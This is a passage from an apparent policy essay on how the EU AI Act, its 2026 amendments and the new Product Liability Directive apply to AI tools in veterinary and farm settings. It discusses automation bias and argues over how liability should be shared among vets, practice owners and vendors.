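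Most veterinary and crop tools will fall outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, but not animal diagnosis or crop advice. The medical-device route applies to products for human patients. In *The EU AI Act and the Food System*, Val (2025) finds that in farming the Act matters most for AI safety components in vehicles and machinery, and criticises it for paying too little attention to animal welfare and the environment.

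The 2026 amendments weakened even that link. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that they moved machinery to Section B of the Act's list of product laws, which already included farm vehicles (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them. A company that sells one model for both human and animal X-rays might have to meet Article 14 for the human version, and a vet could then ask for that version's documents.

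One duty does apply to clinics, farms and advisory services in the EU that use AI at work, whatever the level of risk. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this to a requirement to take measures that support AI literacy. A planted-error test with feedback would be a sensible measure, and probably more useful than a presentation about bias.

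Val notes that people in the EU who are harmed by a defective AI system can also claim compensation from the vendor without proving fault, because the new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a commercial grower cannot claim for a field of wheat, though a pet owner may be able to claim for a dog. The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

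### Liability without the time or information to check

Making reviewers liable may not help them catch more of the model's errors. A vet with 90 seconds for each report can't re-examine every dog, even when liable for mistakes. A vet who has never seen the product's error rates doesn't know which findings to doubt, and Cohen and Gordon object that vets carry the liability without the means to judge the product. Motivating participants with a bonus for accuracy also had no effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Fear of blame may even make matters worse, since a vet can avoid blame for a missed obstruction by ordering an ultrasound for every dog, and an adviser can avoid it by always recommending a spray.

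*Automation bias in the AI Act* also objects to Article 14, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that its awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Experimental evidence supports the objection, because telling people about the bias has seldom been enough to prevent it.

The reply is that someone has to answer for the decision, and only the vet has examined the animal and can order another test or decline to use the AI. If vets could blame the software, they would have less reason to do these things. Liability can also influence the people who set vets' working conditions. A practice owner who may have to pay for a missed obstruction has a reason to buy a better service, lengthen appointments and demand figures from the vendor.

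That reply is convincing only where the person who controls the cause of the error is liable for it. The vet controls the examination, the practice owner sets the caseload and chooses the product, and the vendor knows, or could find out, how often the software misses an obstruction. Doctors seem to take a similar view. In a survey of 88 non-radiologist clinicians cited by Cohen and Gordon, 65.9% thought the hospital should be liable for errors made with AI, 54.5% the radiologist, 44.3% the developer and only 4.5% the referring doctor. A vet in general practice does the referring doctor's job but also carries the liability that a radiologist would.

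A practice can correct some of this by contract, without waiting for the law to change. It can require the vendor to supply error rates for each important finding and to give notice of new versions, and it can guarantee its vets a minimum time per report. It should also take legal advice on its audit records, because a log of five-second reviews could help an owner's lawyer. Some practices may therefore prefer not to keep such a log, but they will then have no way to find out whether their vets are accepting reports unread.
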